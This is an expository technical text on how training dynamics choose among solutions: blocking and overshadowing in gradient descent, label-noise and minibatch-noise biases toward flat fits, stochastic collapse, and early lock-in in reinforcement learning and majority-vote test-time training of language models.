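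The rule is less secure as an account of animal learning than as mathematics. After animals train with both cues, further trials with one cue alone can change their response to the absent one, but the original rule updates only cues that are present. Other theories attribute blocking to a loss of attention to redundant cues. Blocking may depend on conditions that researchers do not fully understand. In *The Elusive Nature of the Blocking Effect* (2016), Maes, Boddez and colleagues reported 15 failures to produce blocking, using procedures similar or identical to those of earlier studies.

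### What carries over to gradient descent

The Rescorla–Wagner rule applies almost unchanged to neural network training, because it is gradient descent on squared error for a linear model with one weight per cue. In the toy model with L = 1, a feature contributes a·w to the output, and this contribution changes at the rate a²(1 − f). Salience therefore corresponds to a², and overshadowing corresponds to the split of the output found earlier for two features of unequal strength. Gradient starvation under cross-entropy extends the same idea to a different loss. The psychology, including attention and any learning about absent cues, does not carry over.

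The Hebbian models are less closely connected to supervised networks. Hebb's rule is gradient ascent on the variance of the cell's output, so it has an objective but no target. A Columbia University problem set on Hebbian learning shows that both kinds of limit come from constrained gradient descent, with subtraction resulting from a fixed sum of the weights and rescaling from a fixed sum of their squares. In either case, competition comes from the constraint, whereas features in a supervised network can compete through the shared error alone.

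Common weight penalties resemble the two limits. Ordinary weight decay shrinks every weight in proportion to its size, so like rescaling it doesn't by itself change the ratio between weights. A penalty on the sum of absolute values subtracts the same amount from every positive weight and can reduce the smaller one to zero first. But neither penalty holds the total fixed, so the Hebbian results about a single winner don't automatically apply.

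Deep networks also amplify small leads, but they do so by multiplying weights together rather than through a subtractive limit. The width of ocular dominance stripes has no counterpart in a fully connected layer, because its hidden units have no positions and so no neighbours to influence.

Blocking is more severe when cues share an error and each effective weight is a product of weights. For example, in the toy model with L = 2 and equal strengths, a tone might already supply 0.988 of the target while the light's effective weight is still at its starting value of 0.0001. Training on both cues then raises each effective weight by the same proportion, about 1.2%, before the error reaches zero. The light ends at 0.000101, compared with 0.006 under the Rescorla–Wagner rule.

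## How gradient noise and label noise choose among solutions that fit equally well

In the toy model's version of blocking, the light never recovers because gradient flow stops once the tone has brought the error to zero. With noise, training can continue after the network fits its data, and the noise can change which feature the network relies on.

### Connected sets of perfect fits

To fit n training examples exactly, a network must satisfy n equations, one per example. Large networks have far more weights than training examples, so many settings of the weights satisfy all n equations. Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, explain that with D weights these perfect fits form a smooth surface of D − n dimensions, as long as no example's gradient is a combination of the others'. The surface may have several disconnected pieces. In the toy model with L =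 2, the perfect fits form the quarter-ellipse a₁u₁² + a₂u₂² = 1, with one end using only feature 1 and the other only feature 2.

Noise can send a run into one of several separate basins, as it does in near-ties, so that different seeds end up with different features. It can also push a run steadily along a connected surface of solutions that fit equally well. The loss and the type of noise determine the direction of this drift, so it tends to make different seeds more alike.

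Drifting is also faster than jumping between basins. According to Li and colleagues, a jump late in training generally takes a number of steps exponential in 1/η, where η is the learning rate, while drifting a noticeable distance takes about 1/η² steps. For η = 0.01, exp(1/η) is about 10⁴³ and 1/η² is 10,000, though both estimates leave out constants.

### How label noise becomes a penalty

The theory of this drift is clearest for label noise, where the experimenter adds a new random number to an example's target each time the example comes up in training. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, showed that this noise acts like a penalty on sharpness, meaning the curvature of the loss summed over all directions in weight space. At a perfect fit under squared error, sharpness equals the squared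 length of the output's gradient, averaged over the examples.

One training example is enough to derive the penalty. Let h be the sharpness, σ² the variance of the label noise ε, and z the distance of the weights from the surface of perfect fits. Near the surface, each step changes z to

new z = (1 − ηh) · z + η · √h · ε

The first term pulls the weights back and the second pushes them away at random. After many steps the variance of z settles at

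ησ² / (2 − ηh) ≈ ησ²/2

To leading order, h cancels. A sharper valley makes the random pushes larger, but it also pulls the weights back more strongly. The loss at distance z is ½hz², so the noise raises the average loss by

½ · h · ησ²/2 = (ησ²/4) · h

This extra loss is smaller where the valley is wider, so the gradient has a small average component along the surface, towards lower sharpness. With batches of B examples, the penalty is (ησ²/4B) times the sharpness. Because the penalty is proportional to η and each step moves the weights by η times the gradient, the drift takes about 1/η² steps.

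The derivation requires independent noise with mean zero and the same variance for every example, and the noise must continue throughout training. The network must also be close to a perfect fit, its outputs must vary smoothly with its weights, and ηh must be small. Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, extended the result to larger learning rates, where the penalty weights the largest curvatures more heavily. They proved that training comes close to a point where the gradient of the loss plus the penalty is nearly zero, though this point need not be the flattest perfect fit.

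They also covered classification, where the experimenter randomly flips each label with probability p. Cross-entropy is then lowest at a margin of ln((1 − p)/p), which is 1.39 for p = 0.2. As with spectral decoupling, the network can't keep reducing the loss by becoming more confident.

Damian and colleagues tested this by training an 18-layer residual network from two starting points that classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly but generalized poorly. The first, found by gradient descent on the full dataset, had 76% test accuracy. The second, found by first training the network on random labels, had 48%. With 20% of labels flipped at random, training from the first starting point reached the same accuracy as ordinary training from random weights, and training from the second came within one percentage point of it. Sharpness fell as test accuracy rose.

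The type of noise matters as well as the amount. In *Shape Matters*, HaoChen, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained a network on CIFAR-100 with large batches, which reduced its accuracy by roughly 15 points compared with small batches. Adding label noise recovered the full loss, but adding Gaussian noise of equal variance to every weight recovered only about 2 points, even with the best-tuned variance. Label noise changes each weight in proportion to that weight's influence on the output, so its strength varies across weight space. This variation biases which solution training reaches, and noise that is equally strong everywhere lacks that bias.

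### The toy model under label noise

In the toy model with L = 2, let p₁ and p₂ be the shares of the output that come from the two features. At a perfect fit, p₁ + p₂ = 1. The output's gradient has components 2a₁u₁ and 2a₂u₂, and since p = a·u² for each feature, the sharpness is

4a₁²u₁² + 4a₂²u₂² = 4(a₁p₁ + a₂p₂)

If the features have strengths 1 and ½, a fit that uses only the stronger one has a sharpness of 4, while a fit that uses only the weaker one has a sharpness of 2. Label noise therefore makes the model rely more on the weaker feature, which is the opposite of the race's effect.

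The drift can also be calculated from the updates. If e is the remaining error, each step multiplies u₁ by 1 + 2ηa₁(e + ε) and u₂ by 1 + 2ηa₂(e + ε). Without noise and with very small steps, the quantity

ln(u₁)/a₁ − ln(u₂)/a₂

stays constant, so it preserves a record of the starting weights. With noise, the random terms in the two logarithms still cancel to first order, but their squares do not. The quantity falls by about 2η²σ²(a₁ − a₂) per step. Because only the squares remain, the drift is almost the same in every run.

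The table continues the earlier example, in which feature 2, with strength ½, supplied 0.5% of the output after the race. It uses η = 0.01 and σ = 0.5.

| Steps with label noise | Feature 2's share of the output | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 3.99 |
| 100,000 | 6% | 3.88 |
| 200,000 | 52% | 2.97 |
| 300,000 | 99% | 2.02 |

At this learning rate, competition between the features takes only about 300 steps to bring the output to 90% of the target. An experimenter who stopped soon afterwards would conclude that the stronger feature had won permanently.

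If the two strengths are equal, every step multiplies both weights by the same factor, so their ratio never changes. The sharpness is the same at every perfect fit, and label noise does not break an exact tie.

Pillaud-Vivien, Reygner and Flammarion (2022), in *Label noise (stochastic) gradient descent implicitly solves the Lasso for quadratic parametrisation*, analysed almost the same model with any number of examples and features. In their two-feature example, their theory predicts a solution that uses only the smaller feature. They exclude the case of equal features. They also found that too much noise drives every weight to zero, which would require ησ² to exceed 2 in the example above, where it is 0.0025.

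### How far the reversal generalizes

The reversal is a constructed illustration in which either feature fits the one training example perfectly and the features differ only in size. In the general model of Pillaud-Vivien and colleagues, label noise adds a penalty on each effective weight in proportion to the feature's average squared value. If all features have the same size, this becomes an ordinary penalty on the sum of the weights, which favours solutions that use few features. In an experiment with 40 examples and 100 features, of which four determined the target, training with label noise recovered those four, while gradient descent and ordinary minibatch training from the same starting point did not.

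Depth changes the result too. The next table gives the toy model's flattest perfect fit for different values of L.

| Multiplicative depth | Equal strengths | Strengths 1 and ½ |
|---|---|---|
| L = 1 | All fits equally flat | All fits equally flat |
| L = 2 | All fits equally flat | Feature 2 supplies 100% |
| L = 3 | Equal shares | Feature 2 supplies 80% |

With L = 1, the output's gradient doesn't depend on the weights, so label noise can't reduce it. Blanc and colleagues likewise found no such effect in ReLU networks with a single trainable layer. With L = 3, label noise should slowly undo the near-total dominance of one weight that exact ties produce. However, the smaller weight would grow at a rate proportional to its own square, so recovery could take extremely long if competition had left that weight tiny.

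The optimizer matters as well. *Adam Reduces a Unique Form of Sharpness* (2025) shows that under label noise, the popular optimizer Adam reduces the sum of the square roots of the curvatures along the individual weights. In the toy model with L = 2, this sum is

2(√(a₁p₁) + √(a₂p₂))

When the features are equally strong, it is 2.83 if they share the output equally and 2 if either one supplies all of it. If the result applies here, Adam would make one feature dominate where plain gradient descent would leave them tied.

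Weight decay opposes label noise in the toy model. It penalizes the sum of squared weights, p₁/a₁ + p₂/a₂, which is smallest when the stronger feature supplies the whole output. For L = 2, a decay of strength λ exactly cancels the drift from label noise when

λ = 2ησ²a₁a₂

In the example above this is 0.0025. Stronger decay would keep the network on feature 1.

### Why minibatch noise is different

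Ordinary training has no added label noise, only the randomness of which examples are in each batch. Under squared error, an example's gradient is proportional to its error, so at a perfect fit every gradient is zero and the choice of batch adds no noise. As HaoChen and colleagues point out, minibatch training that reaches a perfect fit stays there, however badly that fit generalizes. Under cross-entropy, the noise never disappears, but it shrinks as the network becomes more confident.

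Minibatch noise can still affect which fits training reaches. In a simple case with one weight, the loss at the fit has zero curvature for half of the examples and a curvature of 20 for the other half, for an average of 10. With a learning rate of η = 0.12, a step on the full dataset multiplies a small deviation from the fit by 1 − 0.12 · 10 = −0.2, so the deviation quickly shrinks. A step on a single example multiplies it by either 1 or −1.4, so it grows over many steps. Training on one example at a time therefore cannot settle at this fit, although gradient descent on the full dataset can.

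Wu, Wang and Su (2022), in *The alignment property of SGD noise*, turned this argument into a general bound. Minibatch noise tends to be strongest in the directions where the loss curves most, and its variance is roughly proportional to the loss. They proved that training can remain near a perfect fit only if the root of the summed squared curvatures is at most

(1/η) · √(B/μ)

where μ measures how closely the noise lines up with the curved directions. In their experiments, μ depended little on the size of the network. Training leaves a fit that violates the bound exponentially fast.

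This bound rules out fits that are too sharp but doesn't rank the rest. The toy model with L = 2 and a single example has no minibatch noise, but the step size alone imposes a similar limit, because a fit is stable only if its sharpness is below 2/η. With strengths 1 and ½, every perfect fit is stable when η is below 0.5. At η = 0.6 the limit is 3.33, so a perfect fit is stable only if the weaker feature supplies more than a third of the output.

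Minibatch noise can also cause drift before the network fits its data, but this drift may not lower any fixed penalty. Damian and colleagues constructed an example in which minibatch training cycles forever. Data that no network can fit exactly may behave more like label noise. Blanc and colleagues note that adding ±δ to the labels at random is equivalent to training on two copies of each example, one with its target raised by δ and one with its target lowered by δ.

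### Noise that pulls networks towards simpler ones

In the race, training starts near configurations where some neurons have zero weights and then escapes from them, but noise can draw it back toward them. Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, studied sets of weights that minibatch training can never leave once it enters them. In one such set, a neuron has only zero weights, and in another, two neurons in the same layer have identical weights. In both, the network acts like a smaller one, as it does at the saddles described earlier.

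Noise pulls a weight towards zero if the random changes are proportional to the weight. Suppose each step multiplies a weight by 1.6 or 0.6 with equal probability. The average factor is 1.1, but one step of each kind multiplies the weight by 0.96, so in a typical run it shrinks. If the weight grows at rate μ and the noise has size ζ, its logarithm drifts at rate μ − ζ²/2. Noise can therefore hold a network at a saddle, or even at a local maximum of the loss, when ζ²/2 exceeds μ.

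For a single neuron with one input x, squared error and label noise of size ζ, Chen and colleagues proved that the neuron's weights collapse to zero if

ηζ²/2 > |sum of x·y| / (sum of x²)

when the activation function has a slope of 1 at zero. If x takes the values ±c and its sign matches a ±1 label with probability p, the right-hand side is (2p − 1)/c, whereas the feature's strength in the race is c(2p − 1). Higher predictivity helps a feature in both cases, but larger size helps it in the race and makes it more vulnerable to noise.

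Of the two features used earlier to introduce strength, the one with c = 2 that is right 80% of the time grows faster at first but collapses once ηζ²/2 exceeds 0.3, whereas the one with c = 1 that is right 90% of the time survives until ηζ²/2 exceeds 0.8. When all inputs have the same size, noise instead removes the weakest signals. Chen and colleagues showed that a two-layer linear network then does not learn modes with strengths below ηζ²/2. If the learning rate later falls, the network can learn some of these modes, but those that have come closest to zero take the longest to recover.

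They also looked for collapse in two image networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-18. After training, many neurons in the same layer had nearly identical incoming and outgoing weights. Higher learning rates usually left fewer distinct neurons, but changing the batch size had no simple effect. Keeping the learning rate high for longer before lowering it also left fewer distinct neurons and improved test accuracy. This fits the theory, but the longer period also changes other things, and counting neurons doesn't show which features the network lost.

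### How long a network remembers its initialization

If noise and penalties move the weights along the surface of perfect fits, the influence of the starting weights should fade. Blanc and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks on a one-dimensional regression task with 12 points. Networks with different starting weights fit clearly different curves through the points when trained without label noise, but converged on similar, simpler curves when it was added. Li and colleagues proved a related result for a linear model with L = 2, showing that from almost any starting weights, training with label noise finds a target that depends on few features. *On the Learning Dynamics of Two-layer Linear Networks with Label Noise SGD* (2026) describes how label noise moves two-layer linear networks from a "lazy" regime, where weights stay near their starting values, to one where they learn features.

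Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, measured the effect in residual networks trained on CIFAR-10. They varied the starting size 25-fold and recorded how much average test accuracy changed. The results below are for a nine-layer network with batches of 128.

| Training method | Spread in test accuracy across starting sizes |
|---|---|
| Plain minibatch training, learning rate 0.001 | 26.5 points |
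| Adam, same learning rate | 4.3 points |
| Muon, same learning rate | 4.0 points |
| Plain minibatch training, learning rate 0.01, strong weight penalty | 0.3 points |
| Standard recipe with momentum, weight decay and data augmentation | 0.0 points |

Every network in the first row fitted at least 99.5% of its training images, but accuracy on new images ranged from 85.0% for the smallest starting size to 58.6% for the largest. Extending training from 300 to 5,000 passes through the data barely changed this range.

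Das and colleagues explain this with three measures of how far forgetting has progressed. Minibatch noise erases the effect of the starting size in proportion to the sum of η²/B over all steps, a weight penalty in proportion to the sum of λη, and adaptive optimizers such as Adam in proportion to the sum of η. In the first row of the table, the minibatch measure is about 0.0007 after 300 passes and 0.012 after 5,000. With batches of 16 and a learning rate of 0.01, it reaches 4.7, and the spread falls to 9.7 points. Das and colleagues derived these measures from small linear models and use them to organize the results for deep networks, not as theorems.

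The study averaged over ten seeds at each overall size of the starting weights, so a spread of zero across sizes doesn't mean that every seed adopts the same feature. In the theory of image classes with two views, seeds learn different views but have practically the same test accuracy, so this measure would not detect the difference. Erasing the influence of the starting weights also doesn't determine which feature remains, since label noise and weight decay both erase it in the toy model when the strengths differ, but lead to opposite features.

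### Objections to flatness

Researchers often use these results to argue that minibatch training generalizes well because noise leads it to flat fits, and flat fits generalize. One objection is that sharpness depends on how the network represents a function. Suppose a feature of strength 1 has an effective weight that is the product of two weights. If both are 1, the sharpness is 1² + 1² = 2. If they are 10 and 0.1, the output is the same for every input, but the sharpness is 100.01. ReLU networks allow the same kind of rescaling. Wu and colleagues note that some researchers use rescaled measures of flatness for this reason, but that it is unclear whether those measures affect what minibatch training does.

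The objection weakens the claim that flatness predicts generalization more than it weakens the account of training. Gradient descent acts on the network's actual weights, so two ways of writing the same function can train differently. But the objection does mean that a feature's flatness depends on how the network parameterizes it, as the toy model's dependence on L shows.

Flatness can also be a poor guide to generalization when the representation is fixed. In the model that HaoChen and colleagues studied, many perfect fits with moderate curvature generalize badly. Chang and Khanna (2025), in *A Unified Stability Analysis of SAM vs SGD*, cite evidence that equally flat fits can generalize differently. They argue that stability also depends on whether the loss curves in the same directions for different examples. In a two-layer ReLU network, these directions differ when a separate neuron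 memorizes each example, so such a fit is less stable than one that uses the same features for many examples. They predict that sharpness-aware minimization, an optimizer designed to find flat fits, strengthens this preference for shared features.

A shared feature may still be a shortcut. Suppose the larger feature in the toy model with L = 2 is the background and the smaller one is the object. Label noise then moves the network towards the object, which should help on new backgrounds. If the object is the larger feature, the same noise moves the network towards the background. The sharpness falls from 4 to 2 in both cases.

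## Lock-in to early experience in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, noise can change both a network's weights and the examples it trains on next, whereas in supervised training it changes only the weights. An agent takes actions, receives a numerical reward for each, and adjusts its policy to earn more reward. The policy gives each action a probability, so it also determines which actions the agent tries. The agent tries an action more often if it does well early, which gives that action more chances to be reinforced. If the agent stops trying a better action, it gets no further evidence that the action is better.

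### How the better action can lose

A bandit problem is enough to show this. The agent repeatedly picks one of a few actions and gets the reward for each choice immediately. Suppose the better of two actions always gives a reward of 1 and the worse one 0, and the agent picks the better one with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−θ)). Policy gradient methods adjust θ after each choice in proportion to the reward minus a baseline b. The baseline changes individual updates but not their average.

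Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, analysed this problem for natural policy gradient, a variant that divides each update by the probability of the action taken. With learning rate α, the change in θ is

α(1 − b)/p after the better action

α·b/(1 − p) after the worse action

The average change is always +α, towards the better action. But with b = −1, the rewards minus the baseline are 2 and 1, both positive, so the agent becomes more likely to repeat whichever action it just took. The table shows an unlucky run with α = 0.5.

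| Times the agent has picked the worse action in a row | θ | Chance of picking the better action next |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | −1.0 | 27% |
| 2 | −1.7 | 16% |
| 4 | −2.8 | 6% |
| 10 | −5.9 | 0.3% |

Multiplying the probabilities of choosing the worse action at each step gives a 24% chance that a run never tries the better action. With α = 0.1, this chance falls to about 0.2%, because a few bad draws no longer move the policy far. Chung and colleagues ran the same problem 100 times at each of three learning rates. The share of runs that settled on the worse action rose with the learning rate, from 5% to 14% to 22%.

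Ordinary policy gradient omits the division. When b = −1, it lowers θ by only αp after the worse action, so its updates shrink with p, which falls roughly as 1/(αt) after t steps. The agent can avoid the better action forever only if the sum of p over all future steps is finite. That sum is infinite when p falls as 1/(αt), but finite under natural policy gradient, which makes p shrink exponentially.

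### Commitment and baselines

Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, turned this argument into a general test. They suppose that an agent takes the same action at every step and ask how fast the combined probability of all other actions shrinks. If it shrinks as 1/t^κ, where t is the number of steps, the method's committal rate for that action is κ. The rate is 1 for ordinary policy gradient and infinite for natural policy gradient. A method whose rate is above 1 for any suboptimal action is not guaranteed to find the best one.

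Mei and colleagues proved that, in a broad class of methods that learn which actions are good only by trying them, any method that converges faster than 1/t has some chance of settling on the wrong action. They offer this as a reason why popular algorithms such as PPO, which they trace to natural policy gradient, give such different results with different seeds. The result also justifies training several times and keeping the best run. If each run has a 22% chance of failing, the chance that five independent runs all fail is only 0.05%. But the analysis assumes rewards without noise, and it leaves out PPO's limits on how far each update can move the policy.

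The variance of the updates does not explain this kind of lock-in, though researchers usually choose baselines to reduce it. Chung and colleagues compared two baselines that give updates of equal variance, one ½ above the minimum-variance baseline and one ½ below it. The problem had three actions worth 1, 0.7 and 0, and the starting policy chose the best one only 0.6% of the time. All 15 runs with the higher baseline found the best action, while some runs with the lower baseline and some with the minimum-variance baseline settled on the second-best.

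With a high baseline, a mediocre reward lowers the probability of the action that earned it. Any baseline between the best and second-best rewards raises the best action's probability at every step, but choosing one requires knowing those rewards. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that with a more practical baseline, the current policy's average reward, natural policy gradient finds the best action if the learning rate is suitably controlled. This baseline makes the updates less aggressive, though their variance can still grow without limit.

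With ordinary policy gradient, lock-in is temporary. *Small steps no more* (2025) proves that the method eventually finds the best action at any constant learning rate, provided no two actions have the same average reward. But this can take longer than any realistic training run, especially when two good actions have nearly the same average reward.

Lattimore (2026), in *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, studied a problem with two good actions, whose average rewards differ by a small gap Δ, and many poor ones. As the agent abandons the poor actions, it shifts probability to the good ones, and any lead of one over the other grows. In Lattimore's approximation for this early stage, the chance that the worse of the two is ahead approaches

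Φ(−2Δ/√η)

where η is the learning rate and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. This has the same form as the general law for noisy near-ties. With Δ = 0.002 and η = 0.01, the chance is 48%, and lowering it to 2% would take a learning rate of 0.000004, the square of the gap. Lattimore proved that when the learning rate is well above this square, the agent has a substantial chance of not recovering before training ends. The proof needs more than a handful of poor actions. With only two actions in total, a learning rate slightly below Δ is enough to avoid the problem.

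### Ray interference

The features described in earlier sections compete because any one of them can remove the error. In reinforcement learning, progress on one part of a task can stall progress on another, even when the agent needs both.

Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, studied an agent that faces two situations, each with a different correct action. The agent has separate weights for the two situations and one shared weight that favours the same action in both. If J₁ and J₂ are its chances of acting correctly in each, average policy-gradient training gives

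dJ₁/dt = 2J₁²(1 − J₁)² − J₁(1 − J₁)·J₂(1 − J₂)

and the same equation with the labels swapped for J₂. The negative term comes from the shared weight. Suppose J₁ = 0.3 and J₂ = 0.05. Then J₁ rises at a rate of 0.078 while J₂ falls at 0.005. This happens whenever J(1 − J) is more than twice as large for one situation as for the other. The agent then masters situation 1 and reaches a plateau near a saddle, where it has almost no correct actions in situation 2 to learn from.

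Supervised training on the correct actions uses the same shared weight but does not produce such a plateau. At the same starting point, J₁ would rise at a rate of 0.095 and J₂ at 0.057. This is because a supervised learner gets its strongest signal where it performs worst, whereas a reinforcement learning agent that rarely acts correctly rarely receives a reward. Schaul and colleagues could therefore remove the plateaus by giving each situation its own network or by choosing training actions uniformly at random.

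The agent eventually learns both situations, so the starting weights affect the order and delay of learning more than the final policy. When initial performance was low, about 20% of runs hit a plateau where progress slowed to 0.00001 or less. With eight situations, each plateau lasted much longer than the one before. It is less clear how often this happens in large agents. Schaul and colleagues suspect that it happens in some Atari games, but they note that many complex tasks show no plateaus, perhaps because common training techniques already reduce the interference.

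### The primacy bias

Many agents store their experience in a replay buffer and train on it repeatedly, which reduces the new data they need but gives early experience more influence. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) tested an extreme case. They used Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous control, to train a simulated four-legged robot to run. After collecting 100 data points, they updated the networks 100,000 times on those points and then resumed normal training. The agent had still not recovered after almost a million new steps.

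In a second experiment they used a milder version of the same problem, with nine updates per step from the start. The agent performed poorly, so they gave its replay buffer to a freshly initialized copy. The copy's performance rose quickly to near the best possible. The failed agent had therefore collected enough useful data but could not learn from it.

This suggested a simple remedy, periodically reinitializing some or all of the network's layers while keeping the buffer. Nikishin and colleagues tested it on Atari 100k, a set of 26 video games with limited training experience, and on the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated movement tasks. They reset the last layer of SPR, an Atari algorithm, every 20,000 steps. Every 200,000 steps, they reset all the layers of SAC and the last three of the seven layers of DrQ, which learns control from images. The table gives the average of the middle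 half of scores. On Atari, 1 is human level, and on the control tasks the maximum is 1,000.

| Algorithm | Benchmark | Without resets | With resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | Atari 100k | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC | DeepMind Control | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ | DeepMind Control | 569 | 762 |

The 95% intervals with and without resets are well apart for SPR and DrQ but overlap for SAC. Resets helped more when agents reused their data more, improving SPR by over 40% at four updates per step and SAC by over 100% at 32. They brought no major benefit on tasks where the unmodified agent already succeeded, such as making a simulated cheetah run.

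### Overfitting, lost ability to learn, or narrow exploration

An agent can fail to move past its early experience because it has overfitted to that experience, because its network has become hard to train on anything, or because it no longer collects informative data. These causes call for different remedies, and the experiments only partly distinguish them.

Narrow exploration cannot be the main problem in the robot experiment, since a fresh network succeeded with the same data. Nikishin and colleagues found another such case in a task where an agent must swing up a pole and is rewarded only for success. About 2% of the stored attempts had reached the goal, yet the agent made no progress until they added resets. In the bandit problems, by contrast, the agent lacks only data, because its policy consists of a few numbers that could represent the best choice at any time. Lattimore's later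 analysis supports this explanation for near-tied actions.

The evidence for overfitting is that the damage grows with the number of updates on the same data. However, weight penalties and dropout, two standard treatments for overfitting, did not overcome the problem as resets did. This result and the heavily primed agent's failure to benefit from nearly a million new steps both suggest a loss of the ability to learn. Nikishin and colleagues also cite Kumar and colleagues (2020) and Lyle and colleagues (2022), who found that networks trained on their own value estimates gradually lose expressive power. Resets would fix either problem, so their success doesn't show which one an agent had. Training the old network on new, unrelated targets would be a better test, because a network that had only overfitted should still be able to learn them.

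The original random weights seem to matter little here. Resets helped even when Nikishin and colleagues reused the same seed, so that the reset removed the effect of early training but returned the network to weights like those it had started from.

### Majority votes as rewards

Language models can get into a similar loop without any outside reward. In majority-vote test-time training, a model answers an unlabelled question several times, and training rewards the answers that agree with the most common one. The model eventually locks into a single answer to each question, and on hard questions that answer is often wrong. *The Race Is Decided Early!* (Hwang, Park and colleagues, 2026) derives the probability of each outcome from the model's state before training.

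They consider a fixed set of answers, each with a logit z, where an answer's probability is proportional to exp(z). A training step samples G answers. If answer a appears N times and the most common answer makes up a fraction f of the sample, the basic update is

change in z = η · (N/G) · (1 − f) for the most common answer

change in z = −η · (N/G) · f for every other answer

where η is the effective step size. With eight samples split 4, 3 and 1, the three logits change by 0.25η, −0.19η and −0.06η. If one vote had gone the other way between the top two answers, their updates would have swapped. A unanimous sample changes nothing.

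When two answers are close, their gap evolves as in a noisy near-tie, because the leader tends to win more votes but each sample is random. Hwang and colleagues measure time so that one unit contains 1/η steps. Each step adds noise of order η, with variance of order η², so over one unit the variance adds up to order η and the typical displacement to order √η. A starting gap is therefore large or small in comparison with √η. If the gap is β√η, the probability that the runner-up wins approaches

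1 − Φ(β/σ)

as the step size shrinks. Here σ² is the noise variance added over the whole race, with later noise discounted by how much an early lead would have grown by then. The other answers almost never win.

For two answers and groups of three, the constant σ can be calculated directly. A 2–1 vote moves the gap by 4η/9, and three quarters of votes split this way when the answers are equally likely. That gives a noise variance of 4/27 and a growth rate of 1/6 per unit of time, so σ² = (4/27)/(2/6) and σ = 2/3. If the model initially gives the answers probabilities of 55% and 45%, the gap is 0.20. The runner-up then wins 17% of the time with η = 0.1 but only 0.1% of the time with η = 0.01, because the randomness of individual votes averages out more when each vote moves the gap less.

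### How shared parameters move the boundary

In a real network the logits depend on shared weights, so an update to one answer also moves the others. Hwang and colleagues describe this coupling with a matrix, the kernel, which they compute before training. The trailing answers lose votes and their logits fall. If one of the two leaders is more strongly coupled to them, its logit falls too. Equal starting probabilities then no longer give equal chances, and the formula becomes

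1 − Φ((gap + B)/(√η · σ))

where B is the accumulated effect of this spillover, and σ now includes the noise it adds. For a given kernel, B does not shrink with the step size, but the noise does. Suppose B = −0.3 in the example above and σ stays at 2/3. The runner-up now wins 68% of the time with η = 0.1 and 93% with η = 0.01. A smaller learning rate makes the outcome more predictable, but it doesn't always favour the answer that was ahead.

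To test this, Hwang and colleagues trained three language models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on ten-option multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. For each model, they chose 500 questions on which no answer already had a probability near 100%. Before training, they simulated every run with the kernel fixed at its initial value. A run ended when one answer reached 95% probability. In the sets of questions they trained on for 300 steps, none of the 1,792 decided questions later changed to a different winning answer.

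The forecasts' score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better. The simulation used no fitted constants, yet its scores were 0.057 to 0.084 lower than those of a logistic regression fitted to the actual outcomes. The formula with B did almost as well as the simulation. Without B, the formula did much worse, and matching the outcomes would have required assuming steps 12 to 40 times larger than the real ones.

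The forecasts ranked the outcomes better than they estimated their probabilities. The estimates were too extreme for the two smaller models and not extreme enough for the largest. The formula also fails when a third answer overtakes the two leading ones, though a check before training can flag most such cases. All answers were single letters, and the training had no limits on update size and no exploration bonus, so the formula may not apply to long written reasoning.

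### Does training amplify what a language model already prefers?

Majority voting rewards a model's existing preferences by design, but a reward for verified correct answers can amplify them too. Suppose a model solves a problem by one method 20% of the time and by another 10%, fails otherwise, and earns a reward of 1 for success with either method. If every behaviour has its own logit θ, ordinary policy gradient on average changes it at the rate

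dθ/dt = (probability of the behaviour) · (its reward − average reward)

The method used more often therefore gains faster. The quantity exp(−θ₂) − exp(−θ₁) stays constant, which is the toy model's rule for L = 3 with exp(θ) in place of the weight u. When the model's success rate reaches 95%, it uses the first method 83% of the time and the second 12%, so the ratio has grown from 2:1 to about 7:1. Natural policy gradient would on average preserve the ratio, as the toy model does with L = 2.

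Most of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 that Hwang and colleagues review concerns rewards that come from a model's own outputs. Huang and colleagues (2025) found that such self-improvement concentrates probability on the outputs a model already considers most likely. Lin and colleagues (2026) found that a correct minority answer can persist for a while early in majority-vote training, but that afterwards training can hardly undo a wrong majority. Tomihari (2026) used the kernel to explain why reinforcement learning after pretraining raises confidence and reduces diversity. Wilson and colleagues (2026), however, argue that majority rewards can still track verified ones over a batch, because the errors on different questions are inconsistent and cancel out.

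In the MMLU-Pro experiments, training did not always amplify the answer the model preferred at the start. When Hwang and colleagues trained on 64 questions together, the initially preferred answer won on 68% of them, compared with 83% when they trained on each question separately, because updates from the other questions changed many of the winners. For one model, the preferred answer was wrong and the runner-up correct on 113 of the 500 questions, so a change of winner could sometimes help. These figures come from questions chosen for their uncertainty and would be different for the whole benchmark.

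### Remedies and their costs

Resets suit agents whose networks have stopped learning from good data. If the replay buffer lacks informative experience, a fresh network has nothing better to learn from. Resets depend on keeping that buffer, and Nikishin and colleagues found that emptying it at each reset was highly damaging. Performance also collapses briefly after each reset, which may be unacceptable for an agent already in use, and practitioners have to choose how often to reset and how many layers to reset.

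Wider exploration addresses that problem. Chung and colleagues proved that natural policy gradient finds the best action with any bounded baseline if the agent keeps trying every action often enough and reweights the updates to correct for the extra trials. The minimum probability of each action may fall over time, but only more slowly than 1/√t. The agent must deliberately make some poor choices, and the reweighting can make updates noisier before the policy settles on an action. In ray interference, choosing even 10% of actions at random would give the agent something to learn from in situations where it nearly always fails.

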